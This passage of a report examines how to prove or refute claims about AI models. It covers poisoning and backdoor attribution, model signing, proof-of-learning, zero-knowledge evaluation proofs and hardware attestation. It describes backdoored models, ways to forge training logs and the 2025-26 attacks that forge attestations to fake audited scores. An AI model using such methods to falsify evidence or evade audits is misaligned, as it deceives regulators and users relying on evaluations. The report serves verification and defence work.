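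These methods require the training data and a working example of the bad behaviour, which investigators often lack in a dispute. Without an example, the methods cannot help with a claim whose trigger nobody knows, and because they need the training data, usually only the accused can use them. Scale is another difficulty, because the 2025 experiment poisoned one example in 20, whereas Souly and colleagues' 250 documents were a tiny fraction of each model's training text. If someone edited the weights directly, there is no poisoned document to find.

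Sometimes the cause is outside the training data. The patient's notes might contain text that misleads the model. *TracLLM* (2025) describes a way to trace a known wrong answer to passages in the text the model was given. The hospital should check the notes first, since it already has them.

### From the document to the person

Suppose the company finds 250 planted articles about the drug. It can look up their web addresses and the dates when it collected the pages. If the text was posted in comments under invented names, the company may be unable to learn who wrote it. The owner of a website may have been hacked, or may have bought the address after someone else published the page. Even a confirmed author could say that they made an honest error, or wrote the text as a joke and never expected anyone to train a model on it. A poisoner who expects an investigation can also leave clues that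 point to a rival.

Attribution is easier when the developer knows its contributors. In federated learning, many organisations train a shared model by sending in their own updates rather than pooling their data. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) present a method that traces one misclassified input back to the participants responsible. They prove that it can separate malicious participants from honest ones under a formal definition of poisoning, and tested it on five datasets. If several hospitals had trained the discharge-letter model together, the method might trace the harmful updates to one of them. That hospital would still have to find out whether an employee or an intruder had sent them.

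Insiders should be the easiest culprits to identify, because they work through accounts and machines that their employer controls. In October 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with model training for a research project. Posts on Chinese social media had claimed the sabotage affected more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance said these figures were greatly exaggerated and that its commercial products and large language models were unaffected.

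According to Chinese media, the intern had given a different account in a chat group. He said he had left the company after finishing a research paper, and that someone else had altered the code and let him take the blame. In November ByteDance sued him in Beijing, seeking 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology.

The modest sum fits ByteDance's account of the damage better than it fits the rumours, though a company may have little reason to demand tens of millions from a student. ByteDance also had a commercial interest in playing down the harm, and the intern had an interest in denying responsibility. The company was best placed to know what happened, but its public statement gave conclusions without the underlying records. Outsiders can be fairly confident that someone disrupted the training, since both sides said so, but they have much less evidence about who did it and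 how much it cost.

### Who can deny what

A guilty developer can plausibly explain away most of this evidence. It can say that the accuser found the trigger by searching, that the planted documents were collected along with millions of other web pages, or that a former employee acted alone. Each explanation is sometimes true, so nobody can dismiss it without checking records that the developer can withhold.

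An innocent developer will give the same replies as a guilty one, so the replies do little to clear it. It cannot prove that no trigger exists. If it deleted its training data before anyone complained, to save money or protect privacy, it has lost its best evidence, and the deletion may look like a cover-up. Even a developer that kept everything can fail an examination run on the wrong hardware.

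An accuser's lack of proof does not show whether they are honest, because honest and dishonest accusers can both blame it on the company's secrecy. Better evidence does not always help, because an accuser who can name the trigger, the documents and the date has shown that they know what the saboteur knew, and so could be the saboteur.

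## What can a defender prove with records and cryptography?

A company that kept good records can prove several useful things about its model, but not that the model has no backdoor. It usually has to start keeping those records before anyone accuses it, because a later record could have been fabricated to support its defense. The statements below are ordered from easiest to hardest to prove.

### "This file is the one that was tested"

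Suppose the anonymous post had claimed that someone edited the hospital model's weights after the audit. If the auditors had published a hash of the file they tested, the hospital could hash its own copy and compare the two. Even an edit to a few neurons would produce a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash under standard hash functions.

The hospital also needs to know that the published hash came from the auditors, which a digital signature can show. The signer uses a private key to sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message.

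Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a common format for signing models, published by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. With the optional public log, the process has four steps:

1. **Hash.** A program hashes every file that belongs to the model, including its settings and its tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), and lists the hashes in a manifest.
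2. **Sign.** The publisher signs the manifest, so one signature covers all the files. The signature goes in a separate file and leaves the model unchanged.
3. **Log.** The publisher records the signature in a public transparency log, a list that anyone can read and nobody can quietly rewrite.
4. **Check.** The user hashes the downloaded files, compares the results with the manifest, and confirms that the signature came from the expected publisher.

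The log's operator makes rewriting detectable by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing those hashes in pairs, and so on until a single hash remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the final hash is its root. Changing an old entry would change the root, which outsiders have already copied. About 20 hashes are enough to prove that one entry belongs to a log of a million.

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains how the log works with Sigstore, a public signing service. The publisher proves its identity by logging in and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model, so there is no long-lived key to steal. A rogue employee might still sign a model in the company's name, but the signature would appear in the log, where the company could spot it if someone was monitoring the log.

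Some large publishers have adopted model signing. The OpenSSF group released version 1.0 of its signing software in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025). The chip designer NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Google's model-sharing site Kaggle experimented with a prototype that signs models automatically on upload, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025).

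Buyers still cannot count on a model being signed. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a checkpoint that models must pass before an organisation uses them. They assume that many models will lack reliable signed records, and their checkpoint quarantines these models until someone supplies better evidence.

Hashing and signing show that a file has not changed since someone signed it. They do not depend on what the file does, so a signature on a poisoned model is as valid as one on a clean model. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, makes the same point about stored hashes of ordinary software, which can't be used to check whether the bytes "were ever the right bytes".

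In December 2024 intruders got malicious code into several releases from Ultralytics, a maker of image-recognition software. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) recounts that the first bad releases came out of the project's normal release process and carried valid attestations. The intruders uploaded a later batch with a stolen password-like token, and those releases had no attestations. The attestations didn't protect users from the first batch, but they helped investigators work out how each bad release had been published.

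The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, goes too far when it states in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures". A signature can clear a company of altering a file after release, but it can also prove that the company released the faulty file. The same document also says that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

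NVIDIA signs its models just before publication, so its signatures do not cover the period between the end of training and signing. CoSAI warns that an insider could tamper with a model during this gap and recommends signing at the end of training and again just before publication. If an auditor added a third signature, a dispute about the weights could focus on the interval in which the hash changed.

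A changed hash does not prove sabotage. If the hospital's supplier compresses the model to run on cheaper computers, every hash of the weights will change. The supplier should sign the compressed version and explain where it came from, but the auditors' results apply only to the original. Someone would have to test the new file before claiming the same score for it.

Signing also offers less to a hospital that uses the model through the company's website, because the hospital has no file to hash. Sharif points out in a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, that signatures on stored model files do not cover the answers a model gives. Under the proposal, the service would sign each answer and link it to a particular version of the model. The hospital would still rely on the service to name the right version.

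### "This score came from this model on these questions"

The easiest way to support a score is for the auditors to sign it. Their signed report could also include hashes of the weights, the questions and the grading program. If someone later claimed that the company had swapped the questions, anyone with the files could check them against the hashes. But the signature proves only who made the statement, so it would not help against a claim that the company had paid the auditors to lie.

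A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that they did a calculation correctly without revealing some of the numbers they used. The company could use one to prove its model's score while keeping the weights secret, so others would not have to take the auditors' word for the calculation.

The company first publishes a commitment to the weights. Software then turns the model's run into a long list of equations, each linking one intermediate result to the next, that a correct run would satisfy. The software encodes the results so that a single wrong step would change much of the encoding, and a checker who tests a few random points would almost certainly detect the error. Random masking keeps the tested points from revealing the weights.

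In 2024 Tobin South and colleagues applied this idea to evaluations. They combined proofs of a model's individual answers into a certificate that the model, whose weights stayed secret, had achieved a stated score on public data. A user could also request and check a proof that a later answer came from the model named in the certificate.

If the leaderboard in the dispute over Llama 4's ranking had required a proof tied to a commitment, anyone could have checked whether the released weights matched the ones tested. The proof would not have settled the rumour about training on test questions, because a model that has memorised the answers still produces its score through correct computation. It also would not expose a company that tested 20 models and published a proof for only the best one.

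The main obstacle is how long the proofs take to produce. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking a model's output with less computation, gives timings for two proof systems. One took about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. The other, designed for language models, took 803 seconds to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model, after 986 seconds to prepare the commitment.

At the first system's speed, proving one-token answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions would take about a month on a single machine. If the hospital model wrote 1,000 letters of 400 tokens each, the proofs would take more than 33 years. Many machines could share the work, but they would cost money.

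*DiFR* also repeats an estimate that the second system would take 23 days for commitments and 18 days for proofs on a 2,000-token answer. That looks too pessimistic for checking an existing answer, because the weights do not change, so the company can reuse the commitment, and a language model can process a finished text in one run instead of one run per token. But even 13 minutes per letter would be slow for a large test, and the leading models have far more than 13 billion parameters.

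Newer work tries to split the problem into smaller pieces. *NanoZK* (2026), for example, proposes a separate proof for each layer of the model. If the company is willing to show its weights to a trusted evaluator, the evaluator can rerun the questions, which takes much less computation than a proof. A trusted execution environment could also attest to the run, but this requires trusting the hardware.

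### "This model came from this data and code"

An examiner can read every line of a product's source code and still not know whether customers are using a product built from it. Britain faced this problem with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Oxfordshire where security-cleared staff could inspect the code for equipment used in British networks. Huawei funded the centre, and from 2014 a board chaired by a senior British cyber-security official oversaw it.

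In March 2019 the board reported that, despite years of access to Huawei's source code, inspectors could not be confident that the code they had examined matched the software on British networks. The cause was flaws in Huawei's build process, which turns source code into working software. The access did produce useful findings about quality, including serious security defects, which the National Cyber Security Centre did not believe were the result of Chinese state interference.

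The usual remedy for ordinary software is a reproducible build, in which an examiner rebuilds the product from its source code and checks that the result is identical to the version in use. The equivalent for an AI model would be to retrain it from the same data and code, but this is expensive and rarely produces identical weights.

#### Signed records of training

A company can start with a provenance record. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) describes a system in which each supplier signs a manifest for its dataset or software. The developer checks these manifests before training, then signs one for the finished model that links back to them. The evaluator can also sign a manifest for the test set. If someone alters a dataset on its way to the developer, its hash will no longer match the one in the manifest.

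Stokes and colleagues assume that the computers, software tools and signing system are secure. The supplier who signs the dataset must also be honest and careful, because they can sign poisoned documents as easily as clean ones. Web text is particularly hard to authenticate because thousands of strangers wrote it without signing it.

A training log can add detail. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a log that lists the documents used at each step, the model's test results and a commitment to the new weights. Each entry also goes into a running hash:

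*h*ₜ = SHA-256(*h*ₜ₋₁ followed by entry *t*)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and *h*ₜ is the running hash after step *t*. Each hash depends on the one before it, so changing an entry changes every later hash. If the company publishes the final hash when training ends, it can't rewrite the log afterwards without detection. The company could still have logged false entries during training, and the log does not prove that the listed documents produced the listed weights.

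Most public models lack even an unsigned record of their data. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 7.1% of 1.92 million model descriptions on Hugging Face named the training datasets in the standard field. Some of the other models may describe their data elsewhere, but an automated check would not find it.

#### Repeating parts of the training

An examiner can test whether a training log is true by repeating some of the training. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed that developers save checkpoints, along with the data and settings used between them. An examiner can then repeat a few stretches and compare each result with the next checkpoint, which takes much less computation than repeating the whole run.

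The two results will usually differ slightly even if the developer is honest. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the answer back to 100, and adding another 0.4 changes nothing. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary from one run to the next.

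These differences accumulate over a training run. Jia and colleagues repeated the training of a small image classifier with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. The repeat ended up about 96% as far from the original as a model trained independently. When they restarted from the saved weights before every step, the largest difference was about 0.1% of that distance.

Software settings that force a fixed order of calculation reduced the difference over the full run from 96% to 57%, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. For a larger classifier, they did not reduce the difference. An examiner therefore has to compare short segments and allow for rounding differences.

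A dishonest developer can exploit that tolerance. Jia and colleagues argued that faking a log would take at least as much computation as training the model. Within months, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) described a way to fake one with less computation, by slightly altering training examples so that they seem to lead to a chosen model.

In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Fang, Jia and colleagues found that this attack worked only under settings a careful examiner could avoid. They then developed simpler attacks that were harder to avoid. Several of these researchers had helped invent proof-of-learning.

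In one attack, the forger invents a starting point and fills in closely spaced checkpoints on a straight line from there to the finished model. In the forged log, each training step barely changes the weights. When an examiner repeats a step, the weights also barely change, so they end up within the permitted tolerance of the next invented checkpoint. The forger does no training, and the fake passed even when the examiner repeated every step.

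Another attack exploits a shortcut in the original method, which checks only the largest changes in each pass through the data. Fang and colleagues assumed an examiner who checked the five largest. They carried out five large steps honestly and invented the rest, so the examiner always checked the honest ones.

Random checks avoid that problem if the developer has to commit to the log before learning which steps the examiner will choose. *SciCheck* (2026) takes this approach for scientific research. The researcher publishes one Merkle root for all the checkpoints in a pass through the data before the system selects which segments to repeat. If a tenth of the steps were false and each check could recognise a false step, 50 random checks would miss them all about 0.5% of the time.

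Fang and colleagues concluded that building a provably robust version of proof-of-learning requires a better understanding of how neural networks learn. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) likewise lists resistance to forged logs as a problem for future research. A log that passes the original check is therefore weak evidence when the developer has a motive to fake it.

#### Was that all the data?

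Proof-of-learning was a response to model theft, so it only had to stop forgers who wanted to spend less than the cost of training. A developer accused of hiding data may be willing to spend more. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) tried to catch such developers too.

The developer gives an examiner the training data, code and checkpoints. It must also have committed in advance to a random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and the order of the data. This prevents the developer from choosing a convenient seed afterwards. Choi and colleagues say the commitment also rules out the forged logs that Kong and colleagues described.

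The examiner then looks for signs that the model had just learned the listed data. Language models briefly become unusually good at predicting text they have recently trained on, and the effect fades as training continues. For a piece of text *d* and a checkpoint *W*, Choi and colleagues measure this as

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on unseen text − loss on *d*

where loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. If the log is honest, *M* should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on *d*. The researchers observed this pattern in GPT-2, an early language model, and in models with 70 million and 1 billion parameters. The jumps also let an examiner estimate an upper limit on how much of the listed data the developer secretly left out.

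These checks can add as little as 1.3% to the computation used in training. Choi and colleagues report that the checks caught all attacks then known from research on proof-of-learning, but they do not claim that the checks are provably robust. They also warn that any check that uses much less computation than retraining is nearly certain to miss a change to only a few items.

That weakness matters for poisoning because a developer who left 250 poisoned documents off the list would be hiding a change that small. Liu and Sharma (2026) add in *Training Witnesses* that evidence of learning the listed data cannot rule out the use of unlisted data.

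Repeating random segments could help in principle. If the 250 documents fall in 250 different steps and the examiner repeats 1% of all steps, the chance of repeating at least one affected step is about 92%. But one hidden document among thousands may change the weights less than ordinary rounding does, so the examiner could repeat an affected step and see nothing wrong.

In 2024 Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh addressed the rounding problem by having the trainer calculate with extra precision and record how it rounded borderline results, so an examiner could round the same way. This produced identical results on three types of NVIDIA processor for models with up to 117 million parameters. *OVIG* (2026) instead allows results to vary within a tolerance, which it sets by measuring how much honest calculations differ. The results it compares are gradients, the calculated directions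 for changing the weights.

Liu and Sharma package each training step so that the same software can replay it exactly. Their program also records a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after every step in a signed chain, and replays randomly chosen steps. They tested this on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory.

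Liu and Sharma prove that honest training always passes and that the chance of passing with false steps has an upper limit, which the developer can lower by adding more checks. But the fast version relies on a disguised program that runs on the developer's own computers and signs the chain. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot copy, alter or imitate this program. That is a strong assumption when the developer is the suspect and controls the machine, and researchers have broken many earlier programs designed to hide keys this way.

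Examiners also need permission to see the data. Choi and colleagues assume that the developer will trust examiners with its data and weights, but a company may refuse to share these with a competitor or a foreign government. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests repeating parts of the training in a data centre that both sides trust. It also discusses having individual chips save occasional hashes of the weights during training, which would make it harder to invent a log later.

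A zero-knowledge proof of the whole training run would avoid sharing the data, but it is far harder to produce than a proof of one answer. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training takes much longer, often involves randomness, and makes each step depend on the last. Liu and Sharma report that one recent system takes just under a second per step for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, each step would take up to 22 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters, and 100,000 steps could take about four years. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proposes a more efficient method for language models.

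Even a perfect proof of training would only show that the company used the data it listed. If a stranger planted 250 documents in web text and the company unknowingly collected them, an accurate log would include them, and every repeated training step would match the log. The proof would clear the company of lying about its data, but the accuser could still be right that someone had poisoned the model.

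### "This item was not in the data"

Suppose the author of the anonymous post claims that a particular web page taught the hospital model the wrong dose, and the company says it never used the page. If the company made a cryptographic commitment to its full dataset before training, it can prove that the page is not in that dataset without publishing the data.

A company can show that a disputed page is not on its list of documents by hashing every document, sorting the hashes numerically and publishing the root of a Merkle tree built from them. It then hashes the disputed page and reveals the entries on either side of where that hash would fall. If those two entries are adjacent in the list, the page is not on it. An examiner must also confirm that the list is sorted correctly, because the company could easily hide a document by putting it in the wrong place.

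This proves only a limited amount. If another website copied the page and changed a comma, the copy would have a different hash, but the model could still learn the same wrong dose from it. Liu and Sharma reduce the problem with a rolling hash, which a program updates as it moves through a text, so a verifier can search for fragments as well as whole documents. A fragment search can still miss a rewritten version.

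A zero-knowledge proof could allow a broader search. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ZkAudit, a system in which a developer commits to its data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can later ask the developer to run a calculation they choose on the data and prove the result. For example, they could learn how many documents mention the drug alongside a dose above a certain limit, without seeing the documents. The auditors would still have to choose a calculation that measures what they are worried about.

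All these methods depend on the statement in the previous section. Proving that a page is not on the company's list helps little if the company might have trained on something outside it. A developer that wants to deny a claim like the Llama 4 rumour therefore needs a record of the whole training run as well as a searchable list. Few developers could create such a record afterwards, because they would have needed to save checkpoints and fix the order of the data from the start.

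The same records can help an accuser. If the page is in the committed dataset, the company cannot plausibly deny having used it. An examiner could then try retraining a smaller model without the page to test whether the page caused the wrong dose.

### "There is no hidden behaviour"

None of these records can prove that a language model has no backdoor. Even if the company signed every file, proved every score and accounted for every document, the model might still react to a trigger that nobody has noticed. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that dishonestly chosen random numbers can also hide a backdoor in some simple networks.

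Records can still narrow the accusation. If the hashes match and an examiner has confirmed the training log, the accuser can no longer plausibly say that someone swapped the weights after the audit. They would have to point to the data, the training code or the random numbers, all of which an examiner can investigate. Tan and colleagues also recommend limiting what a model can do after it passes their checks, for example by restricting its access to files and networks, because the checks may miss a subtle backdoor.

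| Statement | Method | What must be trusted | Cost | What stays unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This file is the one that was tested | Hashes, a signature and a public log | The hash function and the signer's control of its key | Low | Whether the file was safe when the signer signed it |
| This score came from this model on these questions | A signed report | The evaluator | Low | Whether the evaluator told the truth |
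| This score came from this model on these questions | A zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography and the software that builds the proof | About 13 minutes per run for 13 billion parameters in one system; about 44 minutes per token for 7 billion in another | Whether the model had seen the questions, and whether it has a backdoor |
| This model came from this data and code | Signed provenance records | Everyone who signed a record, and their computers | Low if the developer starts early | Whether training followed the records |
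| This model came from this data and code | Repeated training segments and related checks | The examiner, and a log fixed in advance; for *Training Witnesses*, also a program on the developer's computers | From 1.3% extra computation for Choi and colleagues' checks; up to 19% extra time for *Training Witnesses* | Small changes hidden by rounding, and whether the listed data contain poison |
| This item was not in the data | A search of a committed dataset | The search method, and the proof that the developer used no other data | Low for an exact search, high for a zero-knowledge proof | Whether the data included a reworded version |
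| There is no hidden behaviour | No known method for today's language models | Not applicable | Not applicable | The whole statement |

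## How well do hardware attestations hold up?

A hardware attestation is good evidence against a tampering claim if the accused could not access the computer that produced it, but weak evidence if they own that computer. In 2025, researchers showed how to forge attestations from many current server processors with equipment costing less than $1,000.

A hardware attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, that particular software ran on particular inputs. Evaluators are interested in attestations because they need far less computation than zero-knowledge proofs. Attestations rely on a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that isolates a computation so that even the computer's administrator should be unable to read or change it.

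### From measurement to signature

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how hardware attestation works on AMD server processors. Other manufacturers' systems follow the same basic steps.

1. As the protected software loads, a small security processor inside the chip adds each piece to a running hash, like the one in a training log. Engineers call the final value the measurement.
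2. The running software asks for a report. It can add 64 bytes of its own, which is enough for the hash of a longer document listing, for example, the weights, the questions and the score.
3. The security processor signs the report. It derives the signing key from secrets that AMD fused into the chip at the factory and from the version of the chip's firmware (its built-in software).
4. The verifier checks that a chain of certificates links the key to AMD, and that AMD has not revoked any of them.
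5. The verifier compares the measurement with the value it expects for that software, then checks the firmware version and the 64 added bytes.

The last step depends on knowing the correct hash. Anyone can calculate it if the software is public and builds identically every time, but if the software is secret, the verifier has to accept the developer's value. Imamura (2026) points out in *Attestable Audit* that the verifier then learns only that something with this hash is running.

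The measurement also covers only what the computer loads at startup. Programs usually load a model's weights later, so the measured software has to hash the weights itself and put the hash in the report.

### Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents the most complete design for AI evaluations, which is meant for parties who don't trust each other. In the hospital example, the company would keep its weights secret from everyone. The auditors would show their test code and questions only to a regulator, so that the company could not train on them. The hospital would keep its patients' notes from the company, and the cloud provider hosting the computer would see only encrypted data.

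The protocol has three steps:

1. **Prepare.** If the model is too large for the protected environment, the company sends it there in encrypted form for compression. The environment attests that the smaller model came from the larger one.
2. **Audit.** The company and the auditors each check an attestation that the environment is running the published software. They then send it the encrypted model and the encrypted test. It runs the test and publishes an attestation that links the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. This goes into a public log.
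3. **Use.** The company loads the model into a protected environment, which checks its hash against the log. Each answer the hospital receives has an attestation linking it to the prompt, the model and the audit score.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated virtual machines in Amazon's cloud. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, compressed to four bits per weight, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, summarisation and toxic conversation. They then compared the enclave with ordinary computers.

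| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | Graphics processor, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers, general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave itself reduced speed by only about 10%, but it roughly doubled the cost because it needed a larger rented computer. Most of the slowdown came from running the model on an ordinary processor (CPU), since Nitro Enclaves cannot use a graphics processor (GPU). The paper gives the prototype's cost as 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but that figure is for a CPU without an enclave. At the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

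Even so, attestation is practical where zero-knowledge proofs are not. At 1.84 tokens per second, 1,000 discharge letters of 400 tokens each would take about two and a half days and cost about $23. For a model of similar size, one of the proof systems in the previous section would need more than 33 years on a single machine.

Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that their prototype is slow, needs a compressed model, and requires everyone to trust the hardware manufacturer, in this case Amazon. They expect a version on suitable GPUs to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times, although a model too large for one GPU would still need compression. Their suggestion that auditing the compressed model is a valid approximation of auditing the full one deserves some caution, because the two versions differed by 7.5 percentage points on general knowledge, partly due to other differences in the set-up,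 and nobody checked whether a backdoor would behave the same way in both.

### Evaluations on graphics processors

Newer systems can use GPUs. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) combines Intel's TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine, with NVIDIA's H100, a GPU with its own protected mode. It can attest to training, fine-tuning, compression, evaluation and individual chat sessions.

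Large datasets often don't fit in protected memory, so whoever controls the disk could change them between readings. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record when the program reads it. It combines the hashes in a way that doesn't depend on their order, so the result stays the same when a training program picks records at random.

The overhead was less than 11% for common operations. Chantasantitam and colleagues aimed to keep overhead low relative to other work in the same protected environment, so this figure probably excludes the overhead of the protection itself. That overhead may also be modest, since Jianwei Zhu and colleagues reported in 2024 that the H100's protected mode slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7%. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) notes that Zhu's team traced much of the overhead to moving data between the main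 processor and the GPU.

Imamura's *Attestable Audit*, which has nearly the same name as the Cambridge design, is mainly about software. One protected program inspects a product's secret source code and attests to the findings, while another builds the product from the same code. A customer can then confirm that the running product came from the inspected code without seeing that code. The design could also handle a model's weights, but the prototype ran only a security checker on Python code.

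*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says hardware might be able to prove that a particular safety evaluation gave a particular result, but concludes that the technology needs more research and development before governments could rely on it.

### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

Researchers published three physical attacks on trusted execution environments in autumn 2025, and a software attack followed in 2026. A group from Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap and TEE.fail, and a separate team developed Battering RAM. In the table, SGX and TDX are Intel's systems, SEV-SNP is AMD's, and DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of computer memory.

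| Attack | Products affected | Access and rough cost | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Physical access; about $50 | Read and change protected memory |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Physical access; up to about $1,000 | Steal a signing key and forge attestations |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5; NVIDIA's protected GPU mode indirectly | Physical access and control of the operating system; under $1,000 | Forge Intel attestations, pass NVIDIA's check without protection, and steal keys from AMD's protected machines |
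| BadFuse (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP on EPYC Milan processors | Full administrator control; no physical access | Forge reports for any firmware version |

The attacks cost surprisingly little. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for the necessary equipment, then describes how a hobbyist could assemble it from second-hand parts. Belgian and British researchers built the Battering RAM device for less than €50, according to KU Leuven, where several of them work. The device behaves normally when the computer starts, so it also gets past a start-up check that AMD had added to stop a similar attack.

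The WireTap team extracted an Intel signing key within 45 minutes, as SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports. An intruder would first need physical access to the computer, either on site or in the supply chain. TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system, as Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. The computer's owner already has both the physical access and the control.

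Forged attestations can pass verification. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) describes those forged with WireTap as indistinguishable from valid ones. A forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, reports that the TEE.fail researchers produced a TDX attestation that contained nonsensical measurements but still verified at Intel's highest level of trust.

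TEE.fail matters most for AI evaluations because it undermines the combination that PAL\*M uses. Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own and ran GPU workloads with no protection. A dishonest company could do the same while claiming that its model had earned a high score in a protected environment. PAL\*M explicitly excludes physical attacks like this one from the threats it is meant to resist.

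The BadFuse attack affects older hardware but does not require opening the machine. Shen and Qin (2026) demonstrated it in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* on Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. A verifier can normally guard against a known flaw by rejecting reports from old firmware. BadFuse defeats this precaution because it recovers the secret from which the chip derives its signing keys for every firmware version, so a compromised machine can pass as fully updated.

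### How the manufacturers replied

Intel and AMD both said that the physical attacks fall outside what their products are designed to prevent. Intel repeated this in its announcement on TEE.fail and listed the affected processors, including its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable chips and the Xeon 6. Intel also told the researchers that no update could repair the memory encryption in existing chips. AMD planned no fix either, according to The Hacker News (2025), which reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory.

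AMD issued a security notice about the first stage of the 2026 attack. An AMD expert saw no need to act on BadFuse itself, because an attacker would first have to exploit a flaw that AMD had already disclosed. Asad and colleagues note that AMD patched the original flaw. But Shen and Qin point out that the part of the chip containing the flaw cannot be changed after manufacture and does not stop someone from reinstalling old firmware. A patch therefore gives little assurance about a Milan machine when its owner is the one suspected of tampering.

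Manufacturers leave physical security to the host. This makes sense for a customer who rents a computer in a guarded data centre and worries about hackers or other customers, and Asad and colleagues say that the 2025 attacks confirm the decision. In a dispute over an evaluation, however, the host may be the suspect, and then the physical attacks that manufacturers exclude are the ones that matter.

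Schnabl and colleagues were more optimistic, arguing that memory encryption would keep someone with physical access to the machine from reading its data. That argument no longer holds on TDX and SEV-SNP, two of the systems they designed their protocol to work with. Their prototype uses Nitro Enclaves, which are not in the table.

### Who had access to the machine?

Suppose the company behind the hospital model runs the audit on its own server and publishes an attestation. If the anonymous post accuses the company of changing the score, the attestation cannot disprove the accusation, because the company could have forged the attestation too. The accuser has no evidence of forgery, and a forged attestation would look the same as a real one.

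Renting a computer from a cloud provider does not solve the problem by itself. The company could buy one server with the same type of processor, steal its signing key, and sign a report about an audit that supposedly took place in the cloud. A verifier who accepts any genuine chip would accept the report. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) explains that ordinary attestations do not tie the report to the cloud provider.

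One remedy is to check which chip signed the report. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, proposes that the organisation in charge of a machine sign a certificate for the chip's unique ID. The verifier checks the attestation as usual, then confirms that the chip belongs to that organisation. A key stolen from another machine fails this check because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to that machine's chip. The extra check took about five milliseconds on Intel's systems. Sakurai works for a company that specialises in this technology, but has published the software and the measurements.

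The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared registry of chips and their locations. Its members vote on additions and may have to visit a machine in person. Manufacturers have similar schemes, but these cover only their own products. AMD can issue keys that tie an attestation report to a particular cloud provider, and Intel supports certificates signed by a machine's owner.

Sakurai counts that effort as a disadvantage, which it probably is for everyday use. But a certificate from the owner shows only that the owner vouches for the machine, so a visit by independent witnesses is worth much more when the owner is the accused or is a cloud provider testing its own model. Amazon makes and hosts Nitro Enclaves and also develops AI models, so an enclave would do little to settle a claim that Amazon had falsified its own results.

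A careful host also needs to know where its machines have been, because someone could steal a key from a server and then sell the server to a data centre. Sakurai suggests that when organisations install a machine, they reset the information a thief could use, where the hardware allows it.

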